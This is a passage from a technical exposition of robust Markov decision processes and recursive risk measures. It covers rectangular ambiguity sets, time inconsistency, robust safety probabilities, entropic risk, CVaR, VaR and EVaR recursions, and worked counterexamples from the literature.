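Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of permitted distributions over the next state after action a in state s. The equation assumes sa-rectangularity, meaning that nature can choose a distribution independently for each state-action pair. According to *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020), Iyengar (2005) derived such an equation for countably many states and actions, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) reached similar results for finite systems at about the same time.

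Rectangularity also removes much of the difference between static and dynamic nature. If the agent follows a fixed stationary policy, nature faces its own MDP, which Grand-Clément calls the adversarial MDP. Nature's actions are the permitted distributions, and its reward is the agent's loss. Since some stationary policy is optimal in an MDP, nature gains nothing by changing its model over time.

### Randomising against nature

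In Grand-Clément's example with a hub, a good state and a bad state, suppose now that action 1 leads from the hub to the good state with probability p, and action 2 does so with probability 1 − p. The agent knows only that p lies between 0 and 1. This is like choosing between two doors when a prize is behind the first with probability p and behind the second otherwise.

Consider a single visit to the hub. If the agent takes action 1 with probability x, it reaches the good state with probability

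xp + (1 − x)(1 − p)

For a given x this is linear in p, so its lowest value occurs at p = 0 or p = 1 and equals the smaller of x and 1 − x. Always taking action 1 or always taking action 2 guarantees 0, and choosing each with probability 1/2 guarantees 1/2.

The minimax inequality says that moving second is never a disadvantage:

max over actions of min over p ≤ min over p of max over actions

If the agent has to choose a single action, the left side is 0. The right side is 1/2, because the larger of p and 1 − p is smallest at p = 1/2. Randomising raises the left side to 1/2, making the two sides equal, because nature has to fix p before the random draw selects the action.

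The equation that suits this example allows the actions in a state to share a parameter, as the two actions at the hub share p, and requires independence only between states. This weaker condition is called s-rectangularity. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) developed the theory for it. If x(a) is the probability of taking action a, the state-wise equation is

v(s) = max over x of min over P in 𝒫(s) of Σ x(a) E_P(a)[ r + γ v(s₁) ]

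where each P in 𝒫(s) specifies a distribution P(a) for every action. Grand-Clément proves that if the set is also compact and convex, meaning that it includes its limits and all mixtures of its models, then v is the highest guaranteed return. A stationary policy achieves it, and the value stays the same if nature moves first. The return as a whole is too irregular for the usual minimax theorems, but each one-step expression is linear in x and linear in P, so they apply state by state.

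The best policy may have to randomise, but at each state it needs at most one more action than the dimension of 𝒫(s). The hub's set has one dimension, because p is a single number, so two actions suffice. The best probabilities can be irrational even in simple problems. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, which has two states and γ = 1/2, the agent should take the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

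If nature can pick p separately for each action, the agent reaches the good state with probability xp₁ + (1 − x)p₂. Nature then sets p₁ and p₂ to 0, so every policy, including the even mixture, guarantees only 0. In the door example, this set includes a model in which both doors are empty, which contradicts what the agent knows. Using an sa-rectangular set can therefore be much more cautious than the situation requires.

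In return, the problem becomes simpler because randomising no longer helps, so the agent can always take the same action in a given state. Grand-Clément shows that the set need not be convex. Bäuerle and Glauner prove a similar result for general state spaces and a finite horizon. In their model, nature moves after seeing the agent's action, and both sides have optimal policies without randomisation. They also give an example in which the value changes if nature has to move first.

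### What an agent can gain by learning

Now suppose that p is either 0 or 1 and never changes, and that the agent returns to the hub repeatedly. With γ = 1/2, an agent that reaches the good state with probability c on every visit earns 2c/3 from the hub. Mixing evenly on every visit gives c = 1/2 for either value of p, so it guarantees 1/3.

A policy with memory can do better. The agent mixes evenly on the first visit and learns p from the state that follows, so it picks the right action on every later visit. The first visit contributes 1/4 and the later ones contribute 2/3 discounted by two steps, or 1/6, for a guarantee of 5/12.

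If nature may choose p again at every visit, the first result gives no information about the next one, and the guarantee falls to 1/3. The state-wise Bellman equation gives 1/3 in both cases, so it is exact for dynamic nature but too low for static nature.

Allowing every p between 0 and 1 also brings the static guarantee back to 1/3, because the set then contains p = 1/2, under which both actions succeed half the time whatever the agent has learned. This is why convexity matters in Grand-Clément's theorem. His proof needs the mixtures, and including them can add a model from which the agent can learn nothing useful.

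Wang and colleagues worked through 36 combinations of assumptions about the agent and nature. Each side could base its choices on the whole history, on the present state and time, or on the present state alone. The combinations also differed in the type of ambiguity set and in whether the agent could randomise.

| Ambiguity set and agent | Combinations in which the robust Bellman equation holds |
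|---|---|
| Sa-rectangular, either kind of agent | 9 of 9 |
| S-rectangular and convex, randomising agent | 9 of 9 |
| S-rectangular but not convex, randomising agent | 7 of 9 |
| S-rectangular, agent that may not randomise | 6 of 9 |

In all five failures, the agent can use more information about the past or the time than nature can. Wang and colleagues built their counterexamples by treating the agent as a learner that discovers how nature behaves. They also prove that if swapping the maximum and the minimum in the Bellman equation leaves its solution unchanged, the equation gives the right value regardless of what either side remembers. For an agent with full memory that faces a fixed unknown model, they construct a learning policy that becomes nearly optimal as γ approaches 1.

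### What happens without rectangularity

The robust Bellman operator is a contraction for every compact ambiguity set, rectangular or not. An algorithm can therefore converge to the wrong value, as with the recursion for the highest reward. Grand-Clément shows that rectangularity is in some sense the weakest assumption that ensures a correct recursion.

A recursion that has to work for all rewards needs rectangularity, for the following reason. Suppose a system without decisions is equally likely to start in any of its states, and count only the first reward, which may depend on the next state. The recursion finds the worst next-state distribution for each starting state separately and averages the results. This minimises the average reward over a larger set, in which each state's distribution can come from a different model in 𝒫. The true guarantee minimises the same average over 𝒫 itself.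 The average is linear in the transition probabilities, so if the two minima agree for every choice of rewards, the two compact sets must have the same convex hull, which is the set of all mixtures of their members. The convex hull of 𝒫 must therefore be rectangular.

For general sets, even evaluating a given policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément adapts a proof that uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a traveller on a map of n towns with one-way roads can visit every town once and return home. The system moves along the roads, and nature chooses the probabilities. For each town, the probabilities of the outgoing roads must add up to 1, and so must those of the incoming roads. The system starts in the home town and earns a reward of 1 for each moment spent there and nothing elsewhere, so nature minimizes the reward by making every return take as long as possible.

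The condition on incoming roads limits the average return time to at most n steps, so the expected discounted reward is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ). Nature can reach this bound only if every return takes exactly n steps, which is possible only if the round trip exists. Checking whether the worst case equals the bound therefore solves the travel problem, for which no fast general method is known. The problem is difficult even though the set is convex and the agent has no decisions to make, because the condition on incoming roads links nature's choices across states.

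Rectangular sets avoid this difficulty, but they include models in which every estimate is wrong in the worst direction at once. Suppose a designer puts a 95% confidence interval around an unknown probability in each of 100 states. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 100 intervals contain the true values is only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. To have 95% confidence in all of them together, the designer needs about 99.95% confidence in each. With normally distributed errors, this makes every interval nearly 1.8 times as wide, and the recursion then uses the worst end of each.

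### Plans that no longer look best later

Without rectangularity, an agent can also have good reasons to abandon its own plan. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the system starts in state A or state B with equal probability, and the same unknown p, between 0 and 1, affects both. The best action in A earns 1 − p on average. In B, the agent can choose a safe action that earns 0 or a gamble that earns 2p − 1 on average.

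Before the starting state is known, the best plan is to toss a fair coin in B to decide whether to gamble. The average over both starting states is then

½(1 − p) + ½ × ½(2p − 1) = 1/4

for every p. The plan works as a hedge, because a high p is bad in A but good for the gamble in B. Always taking the safe action in B guarantees only 0, since p could be 1, and always gambling guarantees only 0, since p could be 0.

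Suppose the system starts in B. An agent that recomputes its guarantee from there no longer counts what it would have earned in A. Tossing the coin guarantees only −1/2, while the safe action guarantees 0, so the agent changes its plan. If it always switches to the safe action in B, its guarantee at the outset falls from 1/4 to 0. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best at the start but no longer best when its later stages arrive. If p could take separate values in A and B, the set would be rectangular, and the safe action would be best both before and after the start.

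Xin and Goldberg (2013), in *Time (in)consistency of multistage distributionally robust inventory models with moment constraints*, study the same effect for a warehouse manager who knows only the mean, variance and range of demand in each period. Demand is independent across periods. The manager chooses a policy once in the static version, but recomputes the worst case after each period in the dynamic version.

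The two versions can differ because the worst demand distribution depends on the stock. Suppose demand has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100. By a result of Scarf (1958), the worst distribution for a stock of 200 is a demand of 100 or 300 with equal probability. For a stock of 275, it is 150 with probability 0.8 and 400 with probability 0.2. If last week's sales determine this week's stock, a nature that chooses again each week can pick the worst distribution for that stock, while a static nature must choose one distribution for this week before last week's sales are known.

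Xin and Goldberg find that in some cases no policy is optimal in both versions, and in others only some of the static solutions remain optimal after recomputation. In still other cases, every static solution remains optimal even though its cost differs between the two versions, so time consistency is possible without rectangularity. The dynamic version always has an optimal policy that restocks to a target level, but the static version may not. Shapiro showed earlier that if the manager knows only the mean and the range, the two versions have the same value and always share an optimal policy.

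New information can also make a step-by-step worst case too pessimistic, even when the ambiguity set is moderate. Suppose four scenarios pay 0, 8, 4 and 12, and none may have a probability above 1/2. The lowest expected payment is 2, with half of the probability on 0 and half on 4. Now suppose the agent first learns whether the scenario is in the first pair or the last pair. One permitted model assigns no probability to 8, so under that model a payment of 0 is certain given the first pair. Another permitted model makes the first pair itself certain. A step-by-step calculation combines these two models and gives 0, although no permitted model makes a payment of 0 certain.

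Pichler and Shapiro (2021), in *Mathematical Foundations of Distributionally Robust Multistage Optimization*, analyse such cases and compare two natural ways of defining the worst case after partial information. One updates every model in the set, and the other applies the original rule afresh to the updated probabilities. They can give different answers in general, but agree in the rectangular setting. (Some measures of risk are themselves worst cases over models, so the same question arises for them.)

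Decision theorists arrived at rectangularity by studying preferences. Ellsberg suggested an experiment in which one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability for red in the second urn can explain this, because if red is less likely than one half, black is more likely. Someone who maximises the lowest expected payoff would prefer the first urn, because a bet on either colour guarantees an average of 1/2 there and 0 in the second. The second urn has the same structure as the hub, so tossing a fair coin to pick the colour would raise the second urn's guarantee to 1/2.

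Epstein and Schneider (2003) asked whether preferences of this kind can extend over time. According to Bäuerle and Glauner, Epstein and Schneider's axioms lead to the lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions, and this set must be rectangular for the utility to be recursive and therefore time-consistent. In this theory, called recursive multiple priors, a person updates every distribution in the set after each event and takes the worst case again. Rectangularity ensures that the updated worst cases are consistent with the original one.

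### Long-run averages

Discounting makes the guaranteed return change gradually with the model, whereas without it a tiny change in one probability can change the result completely. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) gives the example of a state that earns nothing but moves at each step with probability ε to a state that earns 1 forever. The long-run average reward, called the gain, is 1 for every positive ε and 0 for ε = 0. The guaranteed gain is therefore 0 if the ambiguity set includes ε = 0, but 1 if the smallest ε in the set is one in a billion. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the discounted value falls from about 50% of its maximum at ε = 0.01 to about 1% at ε = 0.0001.

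Earlier Bellman equations for the robust average reward assumed that the best gain is the same from every starting state. Wang and Atia drop this assumption for finite systems with sa-rectangular sets. They use two equations, one for the gain g and one for the bias h, which measures the temporary advantage of a starting state:

g(s) = max over a of min over P of E_P[g(s₁)]

g(s) + h(s) = max over a of min over P of { r + E_P[h(s₁)] }

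The second equation allows only those actions that achieve g(s) in the first equation, and only those models that minimise the expected gain for the chosen action. The gain has priority because a difference in gain counts n times over n remaining steps, while a difference in bias counts only once. Leaving out either restriction can give the wrong gain.

Every finite solution gives the correct gain for all starting states. It also gives stationary strategies for the agent and nature that are optimal even against opponents who use the whole history. Finite solutions do not always exist, but they do if each ambiguity set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners.

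Even without a finite solution, one deterministic stationary policy achieves the best guaranteed gain from every state. But because the gain can jump, there may be no single model that attains the worst value, only models that approach it.

### The worst-case probability of staying safe

The exact recursion for the probability of staying safe can include a worst case over models. Yang (2017), in *A Dynamic Game Approach to Distributionally Robust Safety Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, considers systems whose disturbances are independent over time but have uncertain distributions. With 𝒟 as the set of permitted distributions, K as the set of safe states and 1_K as its indicator, the highest guaranteed probability of staying safe for k more steps satisfies

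pₖ₊₁(s) = 1_K(s) · max over a of min over μ in 𝒟 of E_μ[pₖ(s₁)]

Nature picks the distribution μ at every step after seeing the agent's action. Both sides can optimise step by step because the score has a product form, as in the reach-avoid game of Kamgarpour and colleagues. Under continuity and compactness conditions, Yang proves that the agent has a deterministic optimal policy that depends only on the state and the time.

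This guarantee requires more information than the viability kernel, which needs only the set of possible disturbances, but less than the exact safety probability, which needs their full distribution. In Yang's numerical tests, the robust method withstood errors in the disturbance distribution, while a standard stochastic method did not. An agent can also minimise another objective while keeping the guaranteed safety probability above a chosen level.

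In the four-state example, suppose the designer knows only that q lies between 0.05 and 0.2. The middle state and the start both have a guaranteed safety probability of 0.8, the lowest value of 1 − q. Only one step is random, so the guarantee is the same whether nature is static or dynamic.

Taking the worst case over models does not correct a recursion that has the expectation and the minimum in the wrong order. With the minimum outside the expectation, the margin recursion gives min{1, 6 − 9q} at the start. This equals 1 for every q in the range, so the worst case over q is also 1, even though one run in five may fail.

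Yang focuses particularly on sets of distributions defined by the mean and variance of the disturbance. Finding the worst case then means searching over infinitely many distributions. Yang uses duality to turn this search into a problem with the same answer but finitely many unknowns and infinitely many constraints.

Such sets can give very cautious guarantees. With normally distributed gusts, the drone that returns to a point 10 metres from a tree had a collision chance of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ per step. If we know only that the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1 metre, the chance can be as high as 1/101. It reaches 1/101 when the gust carries the drone 10 metres towards the tree with probability 1/101 and 10 centimetres away from it otherwise. At 50 gusts a second, the guaranteed probability of surviving one second is only about 61%. The tiny collision probability therefore depended almost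 entirely on assuming a normal distribution.

### If the true model lies outside the set

The guarantee of 0.8 is conditional. If q is really 0.5, the system is safe in only half its runs, even though the calculation was correct.

Over a short horizon, a small error in the set can lower the safety probability only slightly. Suppose that at every step, the true distribution gives each event a probability within δ of the one that some permitted model gives it. The error at each step can then lower the safety probability by at most δ, so over N steps it is at most Nδ below the guarantee. In the four-state example, only one step is uncertain. If q is 0.25, which is 0.05 outside the range, the safety probability is 0.75, which is 0.05 below the guarantee. Over 1,000 uncertain steps, an error of 0.001 per step makes the bound useless, because Nδ is then 1.

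When the set comes from data, we can attach a probability to the condition itself. Grand-Clément notes that if a procedure for building the set captures the true model with at least a given probability, the resulting policy achieves its guaranteed return with at least that probability. Suppose an engineer sees 10 failures in 100 independent test runs. If q were above 0.2, 10 or fewer failures would occur less than 1% of the time. Based on these tests, the engineer can therefore state with 99% confidence that the system will be safe in at least 80% of later runs. This assumes that q is the same in the tests and the later runs, so tests in calm weather do not justify a limit on q in a storm.

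## Which measures of risk between the average and the worst case can be computed recursively?

In the four-state example with q = 1/10, the worst margin of a run is 1 or −3, with an average of 0.6. A designer may find the average too lenient and the worst case too strict. Like both, a risk measure turns a random outcome into a single number, but it can give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the rest. Some risk measures have a recursion that finds the best policy, while for others the obvious recursion gives a wrong answer.

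### Entropic risk

Let X be a random outcome for which larger is better, such as a margin or a total reward. Its entropic risk is

ρ(X) = −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θX)]

where log is the natural logarithm and θ > 0 sets the degree of caution. The exponential magnifies low outcomes before the averaging, and the logarithm converts the result back to the units of X.

For small θ, ρ(X) is approximately E[X] minus θ/2 times the variance of X, so it approaches the average as θ goes to zero. For large θ, let m be the lowest possible outcome and p its probability. Then E[exp(−θX)] lies between p exp(−θm) and exp(−θm), which gives

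m ≤ ρ(X) ≤ m + (1/θ) log(1/p)

As θ grows, the two bounds meet at m, the worst case. By Jensen's inequality, ρ(X) never rises on the way. For the worst margin in the example with q = 1/10:

| θ | Entropic risk of the worst margin |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1 | −0.85 |
| 5 | −2.54 |
| Very large | −3 |

These values also give an upper bound on the probability of failure. If every failing run reaches −d or lower, each one contributes at least exp(θd) to the average inside the logarithm, so the failure probability is at most exp(−θ(d + ρ)). With d = 3, the bound is about 0.117 for θ = 1 and 0.100 for θ = 5, compared with an exact probability of 0.1.

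Entropic risk has its own tower property. Write ρ(X | Y) for the entropic risk of X within each group of outcomes that share the same Y. By definition, exp(−θρ(X | Y)) = E[exp(−θX) | Y]. Averaging both sides over Y and applying the ordinary tower property gives E[exp(−θρ(X | Y))] = E[exp(−θX)]. Taking logarithms and dividing by −θ then gives

ρ(ρ(X | Y)) = ρ(X)

We can therefore calculate the risk in stages. Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, trace risk-sensitive MDPs to Howard and Matheson (1972), who used this exponential criterion on finite state spaces. Let Wₖ(s) be the lowest value of E[exp(−θ × total reward)] that any policy can achieve over k steps from s. Then W₀ = 1, and

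Wₖ₊₁(s) = min over a of E[ exp(−θr) Wₖ(s₁) ]

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the recursion multiplies where the additive Bellman equation adds. It is exact because the expression is affine and increasing in Wₖ(s₁), which is also why the additive equation works. The best entropic risk is −(1/θ) log Wₖ(s), and the agent doesn't need to remember its past rewards.

For the worst margin, we can use the rewards of Nägele and colleagues, again keeping the lowest margin so far in the state. In the example, the rewards are 1, 0, and then 0 or −4. With θ = 1 and q = 1/10, W is 0.9 + 0.1e⁴ ≈ 6.36 at the middle state and e⁻¹ × 6.36 ≈ 2.34 at the start. The negative logarithm of the starting value is −0.85, as in the table.

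### Discounting changes the degree of caution

Write ρ_θ to show the parameter. For a known reward r and a random continuation X,

ρ_θ(r + γX) = r + γ ρ_γθ(X)

The discount factor multiplies the risk-aversion parameter θ as well as the continuation value, so after t steps the parameter has fallen to γᵗθ. An exact recursion therefore needs a separate value function for each time step, and the resulting policy becomes less risk-averse over time.

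Suppose γ = 1/2 and θ = 1, and an agent can take 0 or accept a gamble that wins 3 or loses 1 with equal probability. At the first step, the gamble's entropic risk value is −0.33, so the agent declines it. At the second step, the risk parameter is γθ = 1/2 and the same gamble's value is 0.13, so the agent plans to accept it. If the agent resets the parameter to 1 at the second step, it declines the gamble it had planned to take.

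Keeping θ fixed gives a simpler recursion, V(s) = max over a of ρ_θ(r + γV(s₁)). It is a contraction and gives a policy that doesn't depend on time, but V(s) is no longer the entropic risk of the discounted sum.

θ is also awkward to choose. It has units, so an engineer who switches from metres to centimetres must divide it by 100 to keep the same preferences. In *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*, Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021) consider θ hard to interpret precisely, which makes it less useful for systems with specific safety requirements. In linear systems with quadratic costs and normally distributed noise, too much caution can also make the average of the exponential infinite under every policy. The criterion then no longer distinguishes between policies, which control theorists call "neurotic breakdown".

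### The average of the worst cases

The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average outcome over the worst fraction α of cases. At α = 1 it is the average over all cases, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst case. For the worst margin with q = 1/10, the worst 10% of runs all reach −3, so the CVaR at 10% is −3. Of the worst 20%, half reach −3 and half reach 1, so the CVaR at 20% is −1.

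CVaR also has a dual form, as a worst case over probability models:

CVaR_α(X) = min over P′ of E_P′[X]

Here P′ is any distribution that gives each outcome at most 1/α times its original probability. As in robust MDPs, we can imagine nature choosing P′ to make the average as low as possible. It moves probability to the worst outcomes until they reach this cap. At α = 20%, the cap is five times the original probability, so nature can raise the probability of −3 from 0.1 to 0.5, which lowers the average to −1.

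If the CVaR of the worst margin at level α is non-negative, the failure probability is below α, because otherwise the worst fraction α of runs would consist entirely of failures. The converse is false because CVaR also depends on how deep the failures are. In the example, only 10% of runs fail, but the CVaR is 1 − 0.4/α for α of at least 10%, so it is negative below α = 40%. If the bad end had a margin of −300, the CVaR at 20% would fall from −1 to −149.5.

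This change doesn't affect the value-at-risk (VaR) at level α, which is the highest number that X falls below with probability at most α. At α = 20%, it equals 1 whether the bad end has a margin of −3 or −300. The VaR of the worst margin is non-negative exactly when the failure probability is at most α, so its sign gives the same information as the exact safety probability.

### Static and nested risk

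Suppose a player tosses two fair coins and loses 1 only if both land tails. High losses are bad, so CVaR here is the average of the highest losses. The player loses in a quarter of cases, which is half of the worst 50%, so the CVaR at 50% is 0.5. This is a static risk, measured once on the final outcome.

A nested risk measure is applied again at every step. After a first tail, the loss is 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its average over the worst half is 1. After a first head, the loss is certainly 0. Before the first toss, the value is therefore 1 or 0 with equal probability. Averaging over the worst half again gives a nested CVaR of 1, the same as for a certain loss of 1.

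If the loss occurs only when 20 coins all land tails, its probability is less than one in a million. The static CVaR at 50% is about 0.000002, but the nested CVaR is still 1. The nested calculation allows the probability of tails to double at every toss, from 1/2 to 1, so the set of allowed probability distributions is rectangular. In the static calculation, the probability of a whole sequence can at most double.

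Nested risk measures are often more cautious than static ones, but not always. Suppose a coin toss leads either to a certain loss of 4 or to a gamble that loses 10 with probability 1/5 and nothing otherwise, and take CVaR to be the average loss over the worst half of cases. The gamble's CVaR is 4, the same as the certain loss, so the nested CVaR is 4. The static CVaR is 5.2, because the worst half of all cases includes every loss of 10, and losses of 4 make up the rest.

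Ruszczyński (2010) built a general theory of nested risk for MDPs. Let σ be a one-step risk measure that depends only on the present state, the action and the distribution of the outcome. The value function satisfies

V(s) = max over a of σ( r + γV(s₁) )

The nested calculation defines the quantity, so this recursion, unlike the additive Bellman equation, doesn't need the tower property. The maximum can move inside the nested calculation as long as σ never falls when every outcome rises. If adding a constant to every outcome also adds that constant to σ, the recursion is a contraction for γ < 1.

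Nested risk is time consistent because the agent evaluates each later state the same way before and after reaching it. The undiscounted entropic criterion is time consistent for the same reason, and its static and nested versions are equal.

A nested value is harder to interpret. A static CVaR of −1 at 20% means that the worst fifth of runs average −1. Nested CVaR applies the 20% again at each step to numbers that are already risk values, so the result doesn't correspond to any fixed share of runs. In their paper on maximum costs, Chapman and colleagues give this difficulty as a reason to prefer static CVaR.

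### The order of the minimum still matters

One could try to make the margin recursion cautious by replacing its expectation with a risk measure, so that V(s) = min{g(s), σ(V(s₁))}. But for any risk measure that never falls when outcomes rise and leaves constants unchanged,

σ(min(X, c)) ≤ min(σ(X), c)

The proof is the same as for the expectation, so the recursion with the minimum outside can still report too high a value. In the four-state example with q = 1/10, the values at the start are:

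| Measure | Minimum outside the measure | Measure applied to the worst margin |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 1 | 0.6 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 1 | −1 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 1 | −0.70 | −0.85 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −3 | −3 |
| Worst case | −3 | −3 |

In the second row, the recursion averages the margins 6 and −3 at the middle state and gets 1.5, so the high margin at the good end offsets the failure. The final value is 1, which looks safe even though the designer chose a cautious measure. The two columns agree in the last two rows because those measures use only the failing runs. In general, the state must include the lowest margin so far, as it must for the expectation.

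### A recursion that predicts 100 when the true value is 0

Researchers have also looked for a recursion that computes static CVaR, because of its clear meaning. For a fixed policy there is one, due to Pflug and Pichler (2016). Suppose the next state is i with probability pᵢ, and nature changes this probability to ζᵢ, which may be at most pᵢ/α. Then

CVaR_α(X) = min over ζ of Σ ζᵢ CVaR_αᵢ(X | i), where αᵢ = αζᵢ/pᵢ

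The level changes because nature has already used part of the factor by which it may increase probabilities. If it has doubled the probability of a state, it can apply only half of the original factor to what follows. In nested CVaR, the level is not adjusted, so nature can apply the full factor again at every step.

Chow and colleagues (2015) turned this formula into a method for finding policies. They added the current risk level to the state and put a maximum over actions inside the sum:

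min over ζ of Σ ζᵢ max over a of CVaR_αᵢ(X | i, a)

Several later methods used this recursion, and others applied it to tasks such as motion planning for automated vehicles. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) then proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the recursion can give the wrong value and the wrong policy.

In one of their examples, a system starts in state A or state B with equal probability. State B gives a reward of 200. In state A, the agent has three actions, here called gamble, pass and hedge. The goal is to maximize CVaR over the worst half of runs.

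| Action in A | Payment in A | Nature's worst probability for A | True CVaR at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −600 with probability 1/4, otherwise 600 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Pass | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hedge | −100 or 400 with equal probability | 1/2 | 50 |

We can check the last column without the recursion. Under the hedge, a quarter of all runs yield −100 and the rest of the worst half yield 200, so the worst half averages 50. Under the gamble, the worst half consists of one eighth of all runs, which yield −600, and three eighths, which yield 200, so it averages 0. If the agent passes, every run in the worst half yields 0.

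Now let y be nature's probability for A. Here α and the original probability are both 1/2, so the risk level in A is also y. The recursion picks the best action separately for every y. When y is below 1/2, the best action is to pass, which gives a total of 200(1 − y), and when y is above 1/2, it is to gamble, which gives 400y − 100. The lowest total is 100, at y = 1/2, where passing and gambling tie. The recursion therefore gives a value of 100, although either action has a true CVaR of 0. It never picks the hedge, because at every y one of the other two actions has a higher total.

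The recursion wrongly exchanges a maximum and a minimum. In the true problem, the agent chooses a policy, and nature then chooses the worst reweighting for it. In the recursion, the agent responds to the reweighting. It passes when nature makes A unlikely and gambles when nature makes A likely. No real agent can do this, because the reweighting exists only in the calculation. The agent observes that it is in A, but it does not observe y. By the minimax inequality, moving second cannot hurt the agent, so the prediction is never too low.

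A finer grid of risk levels doesn't remove the error, which is present even in the exact recursion. Hau and colleagues show that the loss from choosing the wrong action can be arbitrarily large and that the error can occur at every risk level strictly between 0 and 1. They suspect that earlier researchers missed it because the recursion is correct for a fixed policy.

The same example shows that static CVaR is not time consistent. Before the start, the hedge is the best plan. Once the system is in A, an agent that recalculates the CVaR at 50% from there gets −100 for the hedge and 0 for the other two actions. It no longer counts the 200 it could have earned in B. If it always abandons the hedge on reaching A, its CVaR at the start falls from 50 to 0.

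### Value-at-risk and entropic value-at-risk

A similar recursion does work for VaR. Suppose the agent wants to reach a target and may fall short with probability at most α. It can divide this allowance among the next states, with a shortfall probability of βᵢ in state i and Σ pᵢβᵢ ≤ α. The VaR is then the highest target that this division makes possible:

VaR_α(X) = max over β of min over i of VaR_βᵢ(X | i)

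The agent chooses both the division and the actions, so the two maxima can be taken in either order. The maximum over actions can also be exchanged with the minimum over next states, because the agent sees the next state before it acts and can maximize the value of each state separately. Hau and colleagues derive this recursion by correcting an earlier one for quantiles. A quantile need not be unique. For a fair coin that pays 0 or 1, every number from 0 to 1 is a median. The VaR at 50% is the highest of these, 1, whereas the earlier work defined its objective as the lowest, 0.

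VaR is easier to optimise than CVaR, but it discards information that a safety engineer may need. In the example with states A and B, all three actions have a VaR of 200 at the 50% level, so VaR gives no reason to choose the hedge.

Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) combines the exponential of entropic risk with a level α:

EVaR_α(X) = sup over θ > 0 of −(1/θ) log( E[exp(−θX)]/α )

The entropic value at risk (EVaR) is never above CVaR at the same level. Ni and Lai (2022) proposed a recursion for EVaR, but Hau and colleagues show that it can give too high a value even when there are no decisions to make. In their counterexample, a system pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. At α = 0.75, the recursion gives 1/3, which is the CVaR, but the EVaR is only about 0.14. Hau and colleagues found a correct decomposition for a fixed policy, but it fails when the agent also has to choose actions, for the same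 reason as with CVaR.

| Measure of the total reward | Recursion for a fixed policy | Recursion that also finds the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic risk | Exact | Exact |
| VaR | Exact, with a risk level in the state | Exact, with a risk level in the state |
| Static CVaR | Exact, with a risk level in the state | Can be too high |
| EVaR | Exact in the corrected form | Can be too high |
| Nested risk | Exact by definition | Exact by definition |

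### Contradictory demands on nature's reweighting

The exchange of maximum and minimum explains why the prediction is too high. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) studied what goes wrong when we evaluate the policy the recursion produces, considering deterministic policies over a finite horizon.

For such a policy there are two minimisation problems. In the definition of static CVaR, nature reweights whole trajectories. In the recursion, it reweights the next states one step at a time, and the policy chooses its action according to the resulting risk level. Multiplying the step-by-step factors along each trajectory always gives a permitted reweighting of trajectories, so the recursion's value is at least the true CVaR. But some reweightings of trajectories don't arise in this way. To do so, they need a risk level for every point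 of every possible trajectory that meets three requirements:

1. The level starts at α and ends at α times the factor that nature applies to the whole trajectory.
2. At each step, the factors for the next states leave the total probability at one.
3. At each level, the policy chooses the action that the agent actually took on that trajectory.

Godbout and Durand prove that the recursion gives the policy's true CVaR if and only if at least one worst reweighting of trajectories meets all three conditions.

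Suppose a policy passes in A at levels up to 1/2 and gambles at higher levels. With α = 1/2, the recursion leaves the probabilities of A and B unchanged, so the level in A is 1/2 and the agent passes. The runs through A then yield 0 and the others 200. The true CVaR is 0, which comes from the worst reweighting, where the probability of the runs through A doubles and the others are removed. The recursion can't use this reweighting because it would raise the level in A to 1, where the policy gambles instead of passing.

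The third requirement always holds when the policy ignores the risk level, so the recursion is exact for ordinary fixed policies. It can also be exact for a policy that uses the level. Godbout and Durand evaluate one that hedges in A at levels of 1/2 or more and passes at lower levels. The recursion gives 50, which is the policy's true CVaR and the best possible. A search for the policy with the highest predicted value still doesn't select it, because the recursion wrongly predicts 100 for another policy.

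The example also shows that a single policy based on the state and risk level may not be optimal for every initial α, although researchers had hoped it would be. When α is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, the best action in A is to pass, hedge or gamble, respectively. In all three cases, the worst reweighting for the best policy leads to a risk level of 1/2 in A, so a policy that depends only on the state and this level can't choose the best action each time. Godbout and Durand therefore recommend training a separate policy for each intended level. They leave open how to recognise a policy with a false value without first calculating the worst reweighting of its trajectories.

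### Tracking the accumulated reward

Another formula for CVaR avoids nature's reweighting altogether:

CVaR_α(X) = max over z of { z − (1/α) E[max(z − X, 0)] }

The number z is a target, and max(z − X, 0) is the amount by which the outcome X falls short of it. We maximize over both the target and the policy, so we can swap the order of the two maximizations without changing the result. Bäuerle and Ott (2011) used this to solve the CVaR problem exactly.

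For a fixed target z, the agent minimises the expected shortfall, which is an ordinary average of a function of the final total. The state must include the reward collected so far, y. Let Hₖ(s, y) be the lowest expected shortfall with k steps left. Then H₀(s, y) = max(z − y, 0), and

Hₖ₊₁(s, y) = min over a of E[ Hₖ(s₁, y + r) ]

After solving this for each z, we choose the target that gives the highest value of z − (1/α) × the expected shortfall.

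In the example with states A and B, the best target is 200. The gamble falls short by 800 in one run out of eight, so its average shortfall is 100. Passing falls short by 200 in half the runs, which also averages 100. The hedge falls short by 300 in a quarter of the runs, which averages 75. The agent therefore hedges, and the CVaR at α = 1/2 is 200 − 2 × 75 = 50.

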